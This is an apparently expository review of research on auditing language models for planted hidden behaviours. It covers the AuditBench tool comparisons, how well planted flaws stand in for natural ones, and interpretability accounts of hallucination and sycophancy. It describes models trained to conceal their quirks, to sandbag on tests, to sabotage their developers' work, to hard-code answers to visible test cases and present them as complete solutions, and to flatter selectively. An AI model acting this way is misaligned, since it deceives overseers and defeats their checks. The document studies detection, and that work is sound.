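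The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the target model and change the target's instructions, and in 12 of them it also had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit up to ten descriptions of possible planted behaviours. A larger Claude model then judged whether any of them described the real one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

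Three of the black-box tools change how the investigator gets text from the model. Prefilling forces the model's answer to begin with chosen words. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without a chat format. Each of these three tools also had a scaffolded version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results together. The seventh black-box tool was Petri, an automated auditor that had already held long conversations with the model. The investigator could read summaries of the 50 conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

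The white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words that the model would produce if it stopped there. These are the main success rates:

| Available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
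| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and any of these three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The best tool raised the audit success rate from 35.5% to 58%, an uplift of 22.5 percentage points. One successful audit with it would still be weak evidence that it works, because the likelihood ratio is only 0.58/0.355, or about 1.6. Establishing an uplift of this size takes many runs with and without the tool.

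SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering were the best white-box tools, and each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On the document-trained models with weaker training against disclosure, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models, and did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against disclosure.

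This result counts against interpretability tools, but the comparison was not quite even. The black-box tools did no better than chat when no helper model wrote the prompts, and none of the white-box tools had such a helper. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools also took no input from the investigator. They always returned results for the same 50 prompts, such as a question about what the model hopes nobody will ask. A researcher who noticed a suspicious answer would normally want to see which features were active during it, but this agent could not check. The result is therefore strong evidence against giving an agent a fixed list of SAE features, but weaker evidence against SAEs in general.

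Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, and in 82.6% with the stronger. The researchers had trained these models on raw text describing the behaviour, so asking for more raw text may simply recover the description. The scaffolded tools brought modest gains on conversation-trained models, and these largely disappeared with the stronger training against disclosure. In that hardest group, 9 of the 12 added tools made the investigator do worse, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 points.

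Honesty steering was harmful overall, possibly because of how Sheshadri and colleagues computed the steering direction. They used one pair of answers from a fictional parenting adviser who had been instructed to play down parents' worries. When asked about this, the adviser admits it in one answer and denies it in the other. The difference between the answers might represent confessing as much as honesty, and the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. Steering with random directions would have been a useful control.

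### A success that would make a good exemplar

One of the AuditBench models is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the document-trained version with weaker training against disclosure, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had SAEs. The SAE features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the model's bias became clear.

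This result was probably not due to chance, but quoting it alone would make SAEs look more useful than they were overall. If SAEs made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of at most 1 success without them and at least 8 with them would be no more than about 1 in 500 for a given model. The chance of such a jump in at least one of the 56 models would still be only about 1 in 10. But the seven additional successes raise the success rate over the SAE tool's 896 runs by only 0.8 percentage points, and the average over all models showed little benefit.

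Sheshadri and colleagues also report that other tools did better than SAEs on the same model. Activation oracles found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each found it in 15. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, including the filter that decides which SAE features the investigator sees. A success on a model outside that set would have been stronger evidence.

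### Sycophancy and invented citations

Several of the planted behaviours are forms of sycophancy, and some were easier to find than others. The flattering models flatter people in ordinary conversations, so chatting with them was enough to identify the behaviour reliably, and no tool could add much.

The models that defer to mistaken users were harder to identify. The investigator identified them in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 with Petri's summaries. Deference may only become apparent after a user has made a mistake and defended it, and Petri's conversations could run to 15 turns. But the summaries made the investigator worse at finding other behaviours. It identified the models that withhold help when users might harm animals in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri. Petri's overall score was lower than that of chat alone, so a developer who looked only at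 the average would have rejected the tool that was better at detecting deference.

Another model praises whatever Anthropic researchers show it but gives everyone else normal feedback. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The difficult part of the diagnosis was finding out which users to pretend to be. As Sheshadri and colleagues explain, when the model wrote messages in the user's role, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared the model's feedback for these users with its feedback for others.

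Invented citations pose a different problem because ordinary language models also invent them. An investigator who catches one false reference has found a real failure, but not necessarily the planted one. AuditBench investigators are asked to report the behaviour and its trigger, so a precise report would have to identify questions about AI safety as the trigger. To establish that, an investigator would need to compare how often the model invents references on AI safety with how often it does so on other subjects, and with how often a normal model invents them.

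Testing a tool on a planted behaviour also requires the behaviour to be clearly present. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 of the behaviours in smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. They decided in advance that a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to trigger prompts, and that its rate had to exceed the original Qwen's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Seven models passed, including the one that invents citations. The models that flatter users and defer to them failed.

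These results do not carry over directly to the Llama models, because those all showed their planted behaviours more strongly than ordinary Llama did. But if an ordinary model already flatters people nearly as much as the altered one, we learn little about a tool from its failure to diagnose the altered model. Researchers should therefore run a check like Kane and colleagues' before any auditing game.

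### Why useful evidence did not lead to a diagnosis

Running the full investigation is resource-intensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output on its own. In one test, they gave the output to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked for ten predictions. In another, a larger model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of output would help an auditor who didn't know it. Some tools did well on these tests but hardly helped the investigator, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

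Part of the gap in the second test may come from hindsight. Someone who knows that a model cheats on programming tests will immediately see why a feature about the format of programming problems is relevant, but an investigator who doesn't know this has to pick it out from many other features. The researchers used this test to separate the quality of the evidence from the difficulty of guessing the behaviour, but developers who use such a test to choose tools may overestimate how much those tools will help. A similar problem arises when people look at a saliency map already knowing what it should show.

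Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. The simplest is that agents did not use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the model's response, they often chose opening words that the model would probably have used anyway. Scaffolding helped because agents no longer had to make these decisions.

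Another reason is that noisy tools distracted agents from investigations that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries tested the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with Petri used their tests to follow up its ideas, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. Honesty steering also created false leads, because the steered model made untrue confessions that agents then investigated. On document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, success was 5 points lower with Petri and 11 points lower with honesty steering than with chat alone.

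The remaining reason is that recognising evidence for a known hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the hypothesis. When given impossible programming problems, one model writes programs that contain the answers to the visible test cases and presents them as complete solutions. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about coding. Agents had the same problem with Petri, a black-box tool. It described a model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation quite accurately, but they mistook this for sycophancy.

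Some tools help mainly once an auditor has a hypothesis. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned a small fraction of a model's trainable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already had a related hidden behaviour to learn it more easily. The method distinguished all seven models that had passed their check from ordinary Qwen, most clearly when the researchers trained 10–20% of the parameters. The training examples only had to be related to the planted behaviour. Because someone has to suggest the behaviour first, the method would have helped little with the programming model until an agent suspected cheating.

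AuditBench measures how well a tool works with a particular investigator. A more capable model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make better use of SAE features, but it might also find more behaviours by chat alone. The tool's uplift could therefore rise or fall, so developers should measure it again whenever the investigator changes.

### What the scoring rule misses

An AuditBench run succeeds if any one of up to ten guesses is right, and wrong guesses are not penalised. The instructions encourage agents to submit close to ten guesses if the evidence supports that many, including guesses in which they have little confidence. Agents with scaffolded text completion have a success rate of 58%. If they submitted ten different guesses in every run, of which at most one could be right, only about 6% of their guesses would be correct. A developer would have to investigate the rest to learn that they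 were wrong.

Ten guesses also make lucky successes more likely. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could submit the same ten for every model and succeed 71% of the time. The agents did not have the list, and the judge required more than a vague match, so the 35.5% for chat alone is not just luck. But a fixed list of ten common worries about AI, such as flattery and self-promotion, might score well above zero. Scoring such a list would show how much of each result comes from guessing.

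Comparing tools with a chat-only baseline removes some of this luck, because every configuration gets ten guesses. But a scaffolded tool that shows the agent 100 different situations could still make the agent's guesses more varied, and so more likely to include the right one, even if the agent can't tell which guess is best. Asking agents to rank their guesses would help, because researchers could then see how often the top guess was right.

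Under this rule, an agent also gets no credit for finding real flaws that nobody planted. After the first round of audits, Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 transcripts for unintended behaviours. In 20.3% of them, the model continued past the end of its answer and invented the user's reply. Almost all of these cases came from models with the stronger training against disclosure, and a mistake in their training data caused the behaviour. An agent that reported this defect would have failed unless it also found the planted behaviour. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, so the published success rates come from the corrected versions.

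Every model in AuditBench also has a planted flaw, and the instructions tell the agent this, so an agent can never correctly conclude that nothing is wrong. It might well submit ten equally confident reports about a Llama model with no planted flaw, and the benchmark would not detect this.

Other auditing games have included benign models for comparison. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested ways to detect models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration consistently restored these models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

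In January 2026, Anthropic ran a blind game with three models that it had trained to sabotage its own work, for example by deleting data, and two benign models. A human auditor working with an agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither benign one. The result is encouraging, but two benign models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

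## How well planted flaws stand in for natural ones

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model a little more on one narrow topic, such as flattery or false facts about cakes. Natural flaws come from much longer training on far more varied data. If narrow training leaves traces that tools can easily detect, a tool could do well on planted flaws and still be useless on natural ones.

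Cloud and Slocum (2025) raised this worry in *Narrow finetuning is different* after Slocum had trained models to believe false facts to test auditing methods. The models brought up the facts in barely related conversations, which made the audits too easy. Two other researchers then applied the logit lens and found words about the false facts in the middle layers before anyone had asked a relevant question.

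A model with a planted flaw is often called a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study. *On model organisms* (2026) argues that mice engineered to develop a particular disease are a better comparison. Mice with engineered cancers are typically young and otherwise healthy, while human patients are often old and have weak immune systems, so a treatment that works on the mice may fail on the patients. Similarly, a model that flatters users because it trained on 3,000 examples of flattery may share only the symptoms of one that learned to flatter because human raters liked it.

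### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how strong the mark is. They gave an original model and its altered version the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text, unrelated to the planted topic, and recorded a middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they then averaged the difference over all the passages:

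δⱼ = average of (h_altered,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

These averages contained a great deal about the topic of the extra training, which suggests that the training had changed the model even when the topic did not come up. The researchers translated the averages into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt and records which words the model produces next. At the most revealing position, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 words were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model. Steering gave similar results. When the researchers added the average difference to a model trained on false claims about cakes and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about cake baking.

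The study covered 33 altered models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent that saw these readings, and could send five prompts to both versions of a model, identified the broad topic of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the readings did so for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. On specific details, which were harder to find, the agent with the readings scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

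These would be excellent results for an interpretability tool if natural flaws left similar traces, but they probably don't. When Minder and colleagues applied the method to models given broad chat training, they found little or no trace of that training. They also compared some altered chat models with versions from before chat training, and the agent still identified the planted topic about as well. A short period of narrow training at the end had obscured everything the models learned from chat training.

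The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the altered model's activations with the original's, but only along the direction δ:

h_new = h_altered + P(h_original − h_altered)

Here P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ. The change made the altered models worse at predicting their own training documents. It also made two of the three models better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant leaning was a mistake. For the third, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than with the comparison directions.

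Diluting the training data with one unrelated document for every ten about the planted topic greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. In one model, however, dilution also noticeably weakened the false beliefs, which may explain part of the apparent improvement.

### Marks in what the models write

Narrow training can also leave traces in a model's text that help black-box tools. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined the smaller, Qwen-based AuditBench models that had been trained on documents about their own behaviour. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned the fictional model or company from those documents. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the model trained to flatter credited a fictional AI's habit of offering personalised praise.

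In a comment on the post, independent researchers reported that an agent with a tool for finding such leaks detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average, compared with 58% for the best tool in the original study. Natural flaws rarely come with documents to leak, so this tool's success may be very weak evidence of how it would do in a real audit.

Others thought the post exaggerated the damage. Arcadia Alignment also reported broken reasoning and weaker instruction-following, but one of AuditBench's creators pointed out that the Qwen models were trained without reasoning and that the benchmark's core results came from Llama models. Another commenter argued that models with deliberately odd characters should be expected to follow instructions less well. These are fair objections to calling the models broken, but that commenter agreed that overly prominent quirks were a problem for difficult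 auditing tests.

### Matching how often a quirk appears

Sheshadri and colleagues had found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations, but they had not made the planted behaviours equally frequent. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) matched the frequency in 61 models with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cake baking, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and two small base models, OLMo and Gemma, each with about a billion parameters.

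Suppose a tool identifies the Italian-food quirk in model A 60% of the time and in model B 20% of the time. If A recommends Italian food in 40 of every 100 answers about food and B in 12, we learn little about their training methods, because A's quirk is more frequent. The researchers would adjust A's training until it also recommended Italian food in about 12 of every 100 answers. If the tool still scored 60% and 20%, the frequency of the quirk could not explain the gap.

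In the experiment, each model answered 435 questions about food. The unaltered OLMo model favoured Italian food in 3.0% of its answers (13), and the seven altered versions did so in 9.2% to 14.5% (40 to 63). The altered versions match each other fairly loosely, since training added 6.2 percentage points to the original rate in one and 11.5 in another, nearly twice as much.

Frequency still can't explain all the differences. The most natural of the seven methods worked the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary training. The OLMo model that acquired the submarine quirk this way mentioned submarines in 80.5% of its answers on military topics, more often than the other submarine models in the main comparison, yet it was among the hardest to read.

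Szablewski and colleagues also checked how often the quirks appeared on unrelated prompts, and the models in the main comparison displayed them at most 1% of the time. An agent that saw only ordinary answers to unrelated prompts usually failed to identify the quirk. It did moderately well on the document-trained OLMo submarine models, so the researchers left these out of their main results.

### Large differences that did not carry over

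The researchers tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. They also tried SAEs but left them out of the main comparison because they found so little valid signal.

Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time in models with the most natural training. In 96 further models that learned a quirk from another model's outputs, the average was 16.3%. More natural training generally made quirks harder to read, although the Italian food quirk was an exception with the logit lens.

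Beyond that, few patterns were stable. A training method that produced an easily readable quirk in one family could produce an obscure one in another, and changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking of the methods again. When the researchers planted the submarine quirk with the same methods but newly generated examples, it was generally harder to read with the logit lens and steering. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the other differences were not just noise, but the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk.

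A tool tested on a single altered model could therefore do well or badly depending on how that model was trained. Testing on ten quirks helps less if all ten came from the same training method.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make quirks harder to read. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two, and made little or no difference in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear improvement, possibly because mixing in their study could also weaken the planted beliefs, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk's frequency constant. This is probably only part of the reason, because in two of the three earlier models the traces faded with much less loss of belief. The earlier study also mixed data only into models trained on documents.

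The best results generally depended on having the unaltered model for comparison. Activation oracles scored about the same on the Italian-food quirk across training methods when they lacked that model, but their scores varied widely between methods when they had it. This makes the tools look less promising for natural flaws, because developers often have no earlier version that is identical except for the flaw.

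### When planting a flaw damages the model

Planted flaws can be too easy to find, but careless training can also make them too hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the Lottery's OLMo models, which covered three quirks. They found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. If narrow training only made quirks easier to read, one might expect the logit lens to work best on the most heavily altered models. With so few models and quirks, however, some other difference in the training could also explain the correlation.

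The benchmark *Pando* (2026) contains a clearer case of damage. Its models follow hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and one group was trained to answer only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, one model from this group gave no reasons, which made it harder to audit. A model that had learned the same rule naturally would probably have given some explanation, even if it was wrong.

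Wang and colleagues then built 163 models with biases in medical reasoning, such as preferring low doses for Asian patients. The Jacobian lens revealed more of this dosing bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models that over-diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis in women, it revealed less of the bias in those that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). Biases can therefore be either easier or harder to detect in models that stay closer to the original, and none of these correlations establishes the cause.

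### What planted flaws can still show

The main argument for planted flaws is still that evaluators already know what the flaw is. Planted flaws can also help rule tools out, because a tool that can't find a flaw narrow training has made conspicuous is unlikely to find a subtler natural one.

A tool's failure to find a planted flaw can be more informative than its success. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool that works on natural flaws would find an easy planted flaw 95% of the time, and a tool that only detects traces of narrow training would find it 80% of the time. If a tool finds the flaw, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which barely changes even odds that the tool works on natural flaws. If it misses the flaw, the ratio is 0.05/0.20, which lowers even odds to 1 to 4.

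By this reasoning, the poor results for SAEs on AuditBench's easiest models are more informative than the successes of other tools there. But the argument assumes that the planted flaw is easy to find. If planting it damaged the model, as in the yes-or-no case, even a good tool might fail. Researchers need to rule out such damage before drawing conclusions from a failure.

Another defence is to make planted flaws harder to find than natural ones. Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, calls models with such flaws worst-case models and counts AuditBench among them. If a tool works on a flaw that is harder to find than any real one, that is strong evidence that it will work on real ones. A commenter objected that merely hoping the planted case is harder is bad security practice, and Ward replied that researchers need good reasons to believe it is. This is difficult to establish. AuditBench's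 models, for example, are trained not to disclose their behaviours, which makes them harder cases than many natural ones, but some of them leak their training documents, which makes them easier.

Cloud and Slocum also give two reasons not to dismiss narrow training. Some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data and deploy them, so flaws in those models may well resemble planted ones. A future model that schemes against its developers might also have those tendencies active in unrelated conversations, which would leave a trace that tools could read. The first reason is solid but covers only some models, and the second is speculative.

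### Recommendations for benchmarks

The studies make several recommendations for testing tools on planted flaws:

- Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting several quirks by many different methods in more than one base model, and not treating the result for any single model as meaningful.
- They also want researchers to match how often the quirk appears in the models they compare, and to report the rates.
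- They recommend including models whose training makes the quirk harder to read.
- Wang and colleagues recommend checking that each altered model still resembles the original in general knowledge, conversation, reasoning style and activations.
- *Pando* recommends comparing each white-box tool with a black-box method that has the same budget and the same record of the model's answers. When its models explained their decisions truthfully, simply prompting them did at least as well as every white-box tool.

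The studies disagree about mixing in unrelated data. Minder and colleagues recommend using as much as possible without losing the planted flaw. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data by default, because it made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's in all six of their comparisons. Their medical models also had almost no readable trace in their activations before mixing, so mixing had nothing to fix. It is probably best to measure the trace first, mix in other data only if there is one, and then remeasure both the trace and how often the flaw appears.

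## Testing proposed mechanisms of hallucination and sycophancy

Ordinary training can produce hallucination and sycophancy without anyone planting them. Researchers have proposed mechanisms for both, meaning accounts of the internal signals that lead a model to invent an answer or to give in to a user who is wrong. The case for such a mechanism depends on how well it does on four questions:

- Does it predict failures on new data?
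- Does it separate the failure from behaviour that only looks similar?
- Does changing it alter the behaviour more than a simple baseline does, such as an instruction in the prompt or a push in a random direction?
- What share of the failures does it account for?

A proposed mechanism can do well on the first three tests and still explain too few failures to be of much use. Suppose a model invents 200 answers, and researchers reset a suspect signal to the value it has when the model behaves well. If this prevents 50 of them, and an equally large random change prevents 10, the mechanism accounts for about 40 of the 200 answers, or 20%. Even if the explanation is entirely right about those 40, the developer still has to explain the other 160.

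### The familiar-name account of hallucination

The best-known account of hallucination comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They first trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features much like those of an SAE. An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, which of these features strengthened or suppressed which others on the way to the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing groups of features in Claude itself.

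In the case of factual questions about people and things, the account goes like this:

1. Features that stand for "I can't answer this" are active by default.
2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates a group of "known entity" features.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers with whatever it recalls about the name.
4. An unfamiliar name leaves the default in place, so the model says that it doesn't know.

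Some hallucinations would then be misfires of step 3, because a model can recognise a person's name without knowing the fact that the user wants. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks that fact, and the model then makes up an answer.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes that prove only that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. These cases are better evidence than examples alone, because the researchers also checked what happened to the model's output when they intervened. But developers can't use them to estimate how many hallucinations are misfires.

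### Features for known and unknown names

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had used SAEs to find similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the names in between. They then scored every SAE feature:

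separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7, the difference between the two rates. The feature with the highest score on its worst category was chosen, which rules out one that works only for films. Reversing the subtraction gave a feature for unknown names, which responds to "Michael Joordan" and to a supposed Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

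When Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma with the unknown-name feature, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. The model normally declined to answer a question about an invented basketball player, Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when they steered it with the known-name feature. Across all the questions, however, the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in a larger Gemma and in Llama.

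Ferrando and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. When they steered with the unknown-name feature, certain later heads that normally retrieve facts about the name attended to it less. This suggests how the feature could interfere with recall as well as encourage refusal.

The features hold up fairly well on new names. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested them on 800 held-out names and found an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-name feature and 0.745 for the unknown-name one. But these figures measure how well the features distinguish known names from unknown ones, whereas a misfire involves a familiar name with a missing fact. The labels don't identify such cases well. Ferrando and colleagues dropped names about which the model got exactly one fact right, although misfires seem especially likely for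 those names. A more direct test would use questions whose answers the model doesn't know, and check whether stronger activation of the known-name feature makes the model more likely to invent an answer rather than decline.

Another feature comes closest to predicting errors. Ferrando and colleagues excluded questions the model declined to answer, then looked for features whose activation just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers. The best one in an older Gemma model responds to phrases such as "for reasons unknown". It predicted errors on held-out questions with an AUROC of 0.73. That is clearly better than guessing, but a developer would want to know whether it beats a method that needs no SAE, such as using the probability the model gives to its own answer.

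### Why steering can work on a feature the model doesn't use

Steering a feature to a chosen value shows what the model does at that value. To conclude that the feature explains the model's ordinary behaviour, researchers also need to know whether it ever reaches that value without steering.

Che and Li first reproduced the steering result. Gemma declined to answer 33.0% of 400 questions about unknown names without steering, and 79.0% when steered with the unknown-name feature. Under the original study's scoring rule, which is based on stock phrases, the steered rate was 92.3%. But steering pushed the feature's value to about 118, well above its median of 4.8 and maximum of 31.7 on ordinary prompts.

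Suppose, for example, that a later unit in the network outputs max(z − 40, 0), where z is the feature's value. On ordinary prompts z stays below 32, so the unit outputs 0 and the feature has no effect through it. If steering raises z to 118, the unit outputs 78, which could easily change the answer. Steering would then have worked through a route that is never active on ordinary prompts.

Che and Li tested this by setting the feature to chosen values at the last token of the name. Setting it to 15.5, near the top of its ordinary range, raised the rate of declining from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change that could easily be chance. Setting it to about 118 raised the rate to 49.0%. The effect is smaller than with the published steering, which also changes the tokens after the name. A small edit at one token can still work. When they set a direction for refusing instructions to an ordinary value, refusals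 rose by 29 percentage points.

They also swapped values between matched questions. Each pair had one question about a known name and one about an unknown name, and the natural gap is how much more often the model declines the unknown ones. They could install the unknown question's value in the known question, or remove it from the unknown question by putting the known question's value there:

installed share = (rate of declining known names after the swap − rate before) / natural gap

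removed share = (rate of declining unknown names before the swap − rate after) / natural gap

If a feature carries the whole difference, both shares are 1. The positive control was the same test on 147 features that a small model uses to match verbs to singular and plural subjects.

| What Che and Li swapped | Installed share | Removed share |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar features (positive control) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
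| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The Gemma comparison used 148 pairs, and the model declined 41 more questions about unknown names than about known ones. Installing the unknown-name feature's value reproduced a net 5 of those 41 refusals, and removing it eliminated 3. For the known-name feature, the corresponding numbers were 2 and 8. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. The 5 and 2 reproduced refusals are 12% and 5% of the difference between known and unknown names, not of all hallucinations.

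The directions in the last two rows are differences between average activations on known and unknown names, computed without an SAE. Installing the Llama direction is nearly enough to make the model decline, but removing it has little effect, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the direction has a large effect and installing it has a fairly small one. Either test alone would have been misleading about both directions.

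Another of Che and Li's tests used pairs of names for the same thing. For example, one video game is called both "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F", and a model may answer a question correctly under one name but not the other. Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the activation contained the useful information. Copying only the known-name feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The feature responds more strongly to common names, but it doesn't seem to carry the information that makes questions using them easier to answer.

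These results are evidence against single SAE features as an explanation in Gemma, but much weaker evidence against the account of Claude, which involves groups of features in a different model. Backup routes could also hide a feature's real contribution when researchers edit only one layer and one token. Still, anyone who cites the Gemma steering as support for the familiar-name account now has to explain why ordinary values of the feature have so little effect.

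### How many hallucinations could this explain?

None of this work measures the share of hallucinations caused by misfires, but Che and Li's results suggest that it is small in Gemma, at least for obscure names. Without steering, the model declined only about a third of the questions about unknown names. It attempted the rest, and most of those answers were presumably wrong, since the model had already got every fact about these names wrong. The known-name feature is usually off for such names, so most of the invented answers probably occurred without a misfire. A model that answers by default also fits badly with step 1 of the Claude account. Developers train models to decline in different ways, so the mechanism may differ between models.

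Many hallucinations also don't involve names. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model's activations drift from layer to layer towards ideas that often occurred together in training. In one of their examples, the model continues a prompt about a river bank with text about finance. They studied models with 135 million to about 1 billion parameters and had a language model score how faithfully different tools explained each answer. Their tool averaged 0.71, compared with 0.59 for causal tracing, which measures the effect of changing internal activations.

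That score is weak evidence for the drift account. The judge saw the prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer and a proposed explanation, but not the model's activations. The scoring rules emphasised whether the explanation identified the decisive word in the prompt, such as "river", which a person could do from the prompt alone. Having the judge score explanations written without access to the model would show how much of the 0.71 depends on the tool.

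### What a sycophancy signal might really be tracking

Sycophancy covers at least two behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, a model gives up a correct answer to match the user's wrong one. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user excessively. A model can do either without the other. It might reply "What a brilliant theory, but the answer is helium", or it might curtly change its answer from helium to hydrogen to match the user's. A tool that detects one behaviour may therefore miss the other.

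In most sycophancy experiments the user is always wrong, so when the model gives in, it also says something false and agrees with someone. A signal that tracks falsehood or agreement of any kind would therefore predict the failure. To tell these signals apart, researchers need cases in which the user is right.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) presented a Llama model with both sides of each topic. For example, the user thinks cats are better than dogs in one conversation and that dogs are better than cats in another. Buchan classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. On factual topics, such as whether the Earth is flat or round, the model should agree with only one side.

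Buchan then computed a steering direction in the usual way, as the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. It is easy to see how this can go wrong. Suppose that agreeing for any reason adds a vector g to the activations, that agreeing only to please the user adds a further vector s, and that half of the agreeing examples are of the second kind. The direction is then

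v = −(g + s/2)

Adding v reduces the tendency to please, but it reduces agreement in general even more.

In the experiment, steering cut agreement on sycophantic topics (such as cats and dogs) by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It also cut agreement with correct factual statements (such as that the Earth is round) by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. The gap between the two reductions was 75 percentage points, compared with 7 for a random direction. An evaluation that used only statements the model should reject would have missed the drop in agreement with correct ones.

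The activations for the two kinds of agreement differed, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. Buchan's explanation is that a distinction can be readable in a model's activations without being usable for steering, at least with a direction this crude.

Buchan also predicted how much steering would reduce the model's agreement on 12 new topics. The prediction used the lower of the model's two agreement rates on each topic, which measures how far it agrees with everyone, and had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual effect. However, this measure needs only the model's answers, and it predicts which topics steering will affect, not when the model will be sycophantic. It was also far off on one topic, the ethics of zoos. The model agreed with both sides, but steering reduced its agreement by only 24 points when the formula predicted 72.

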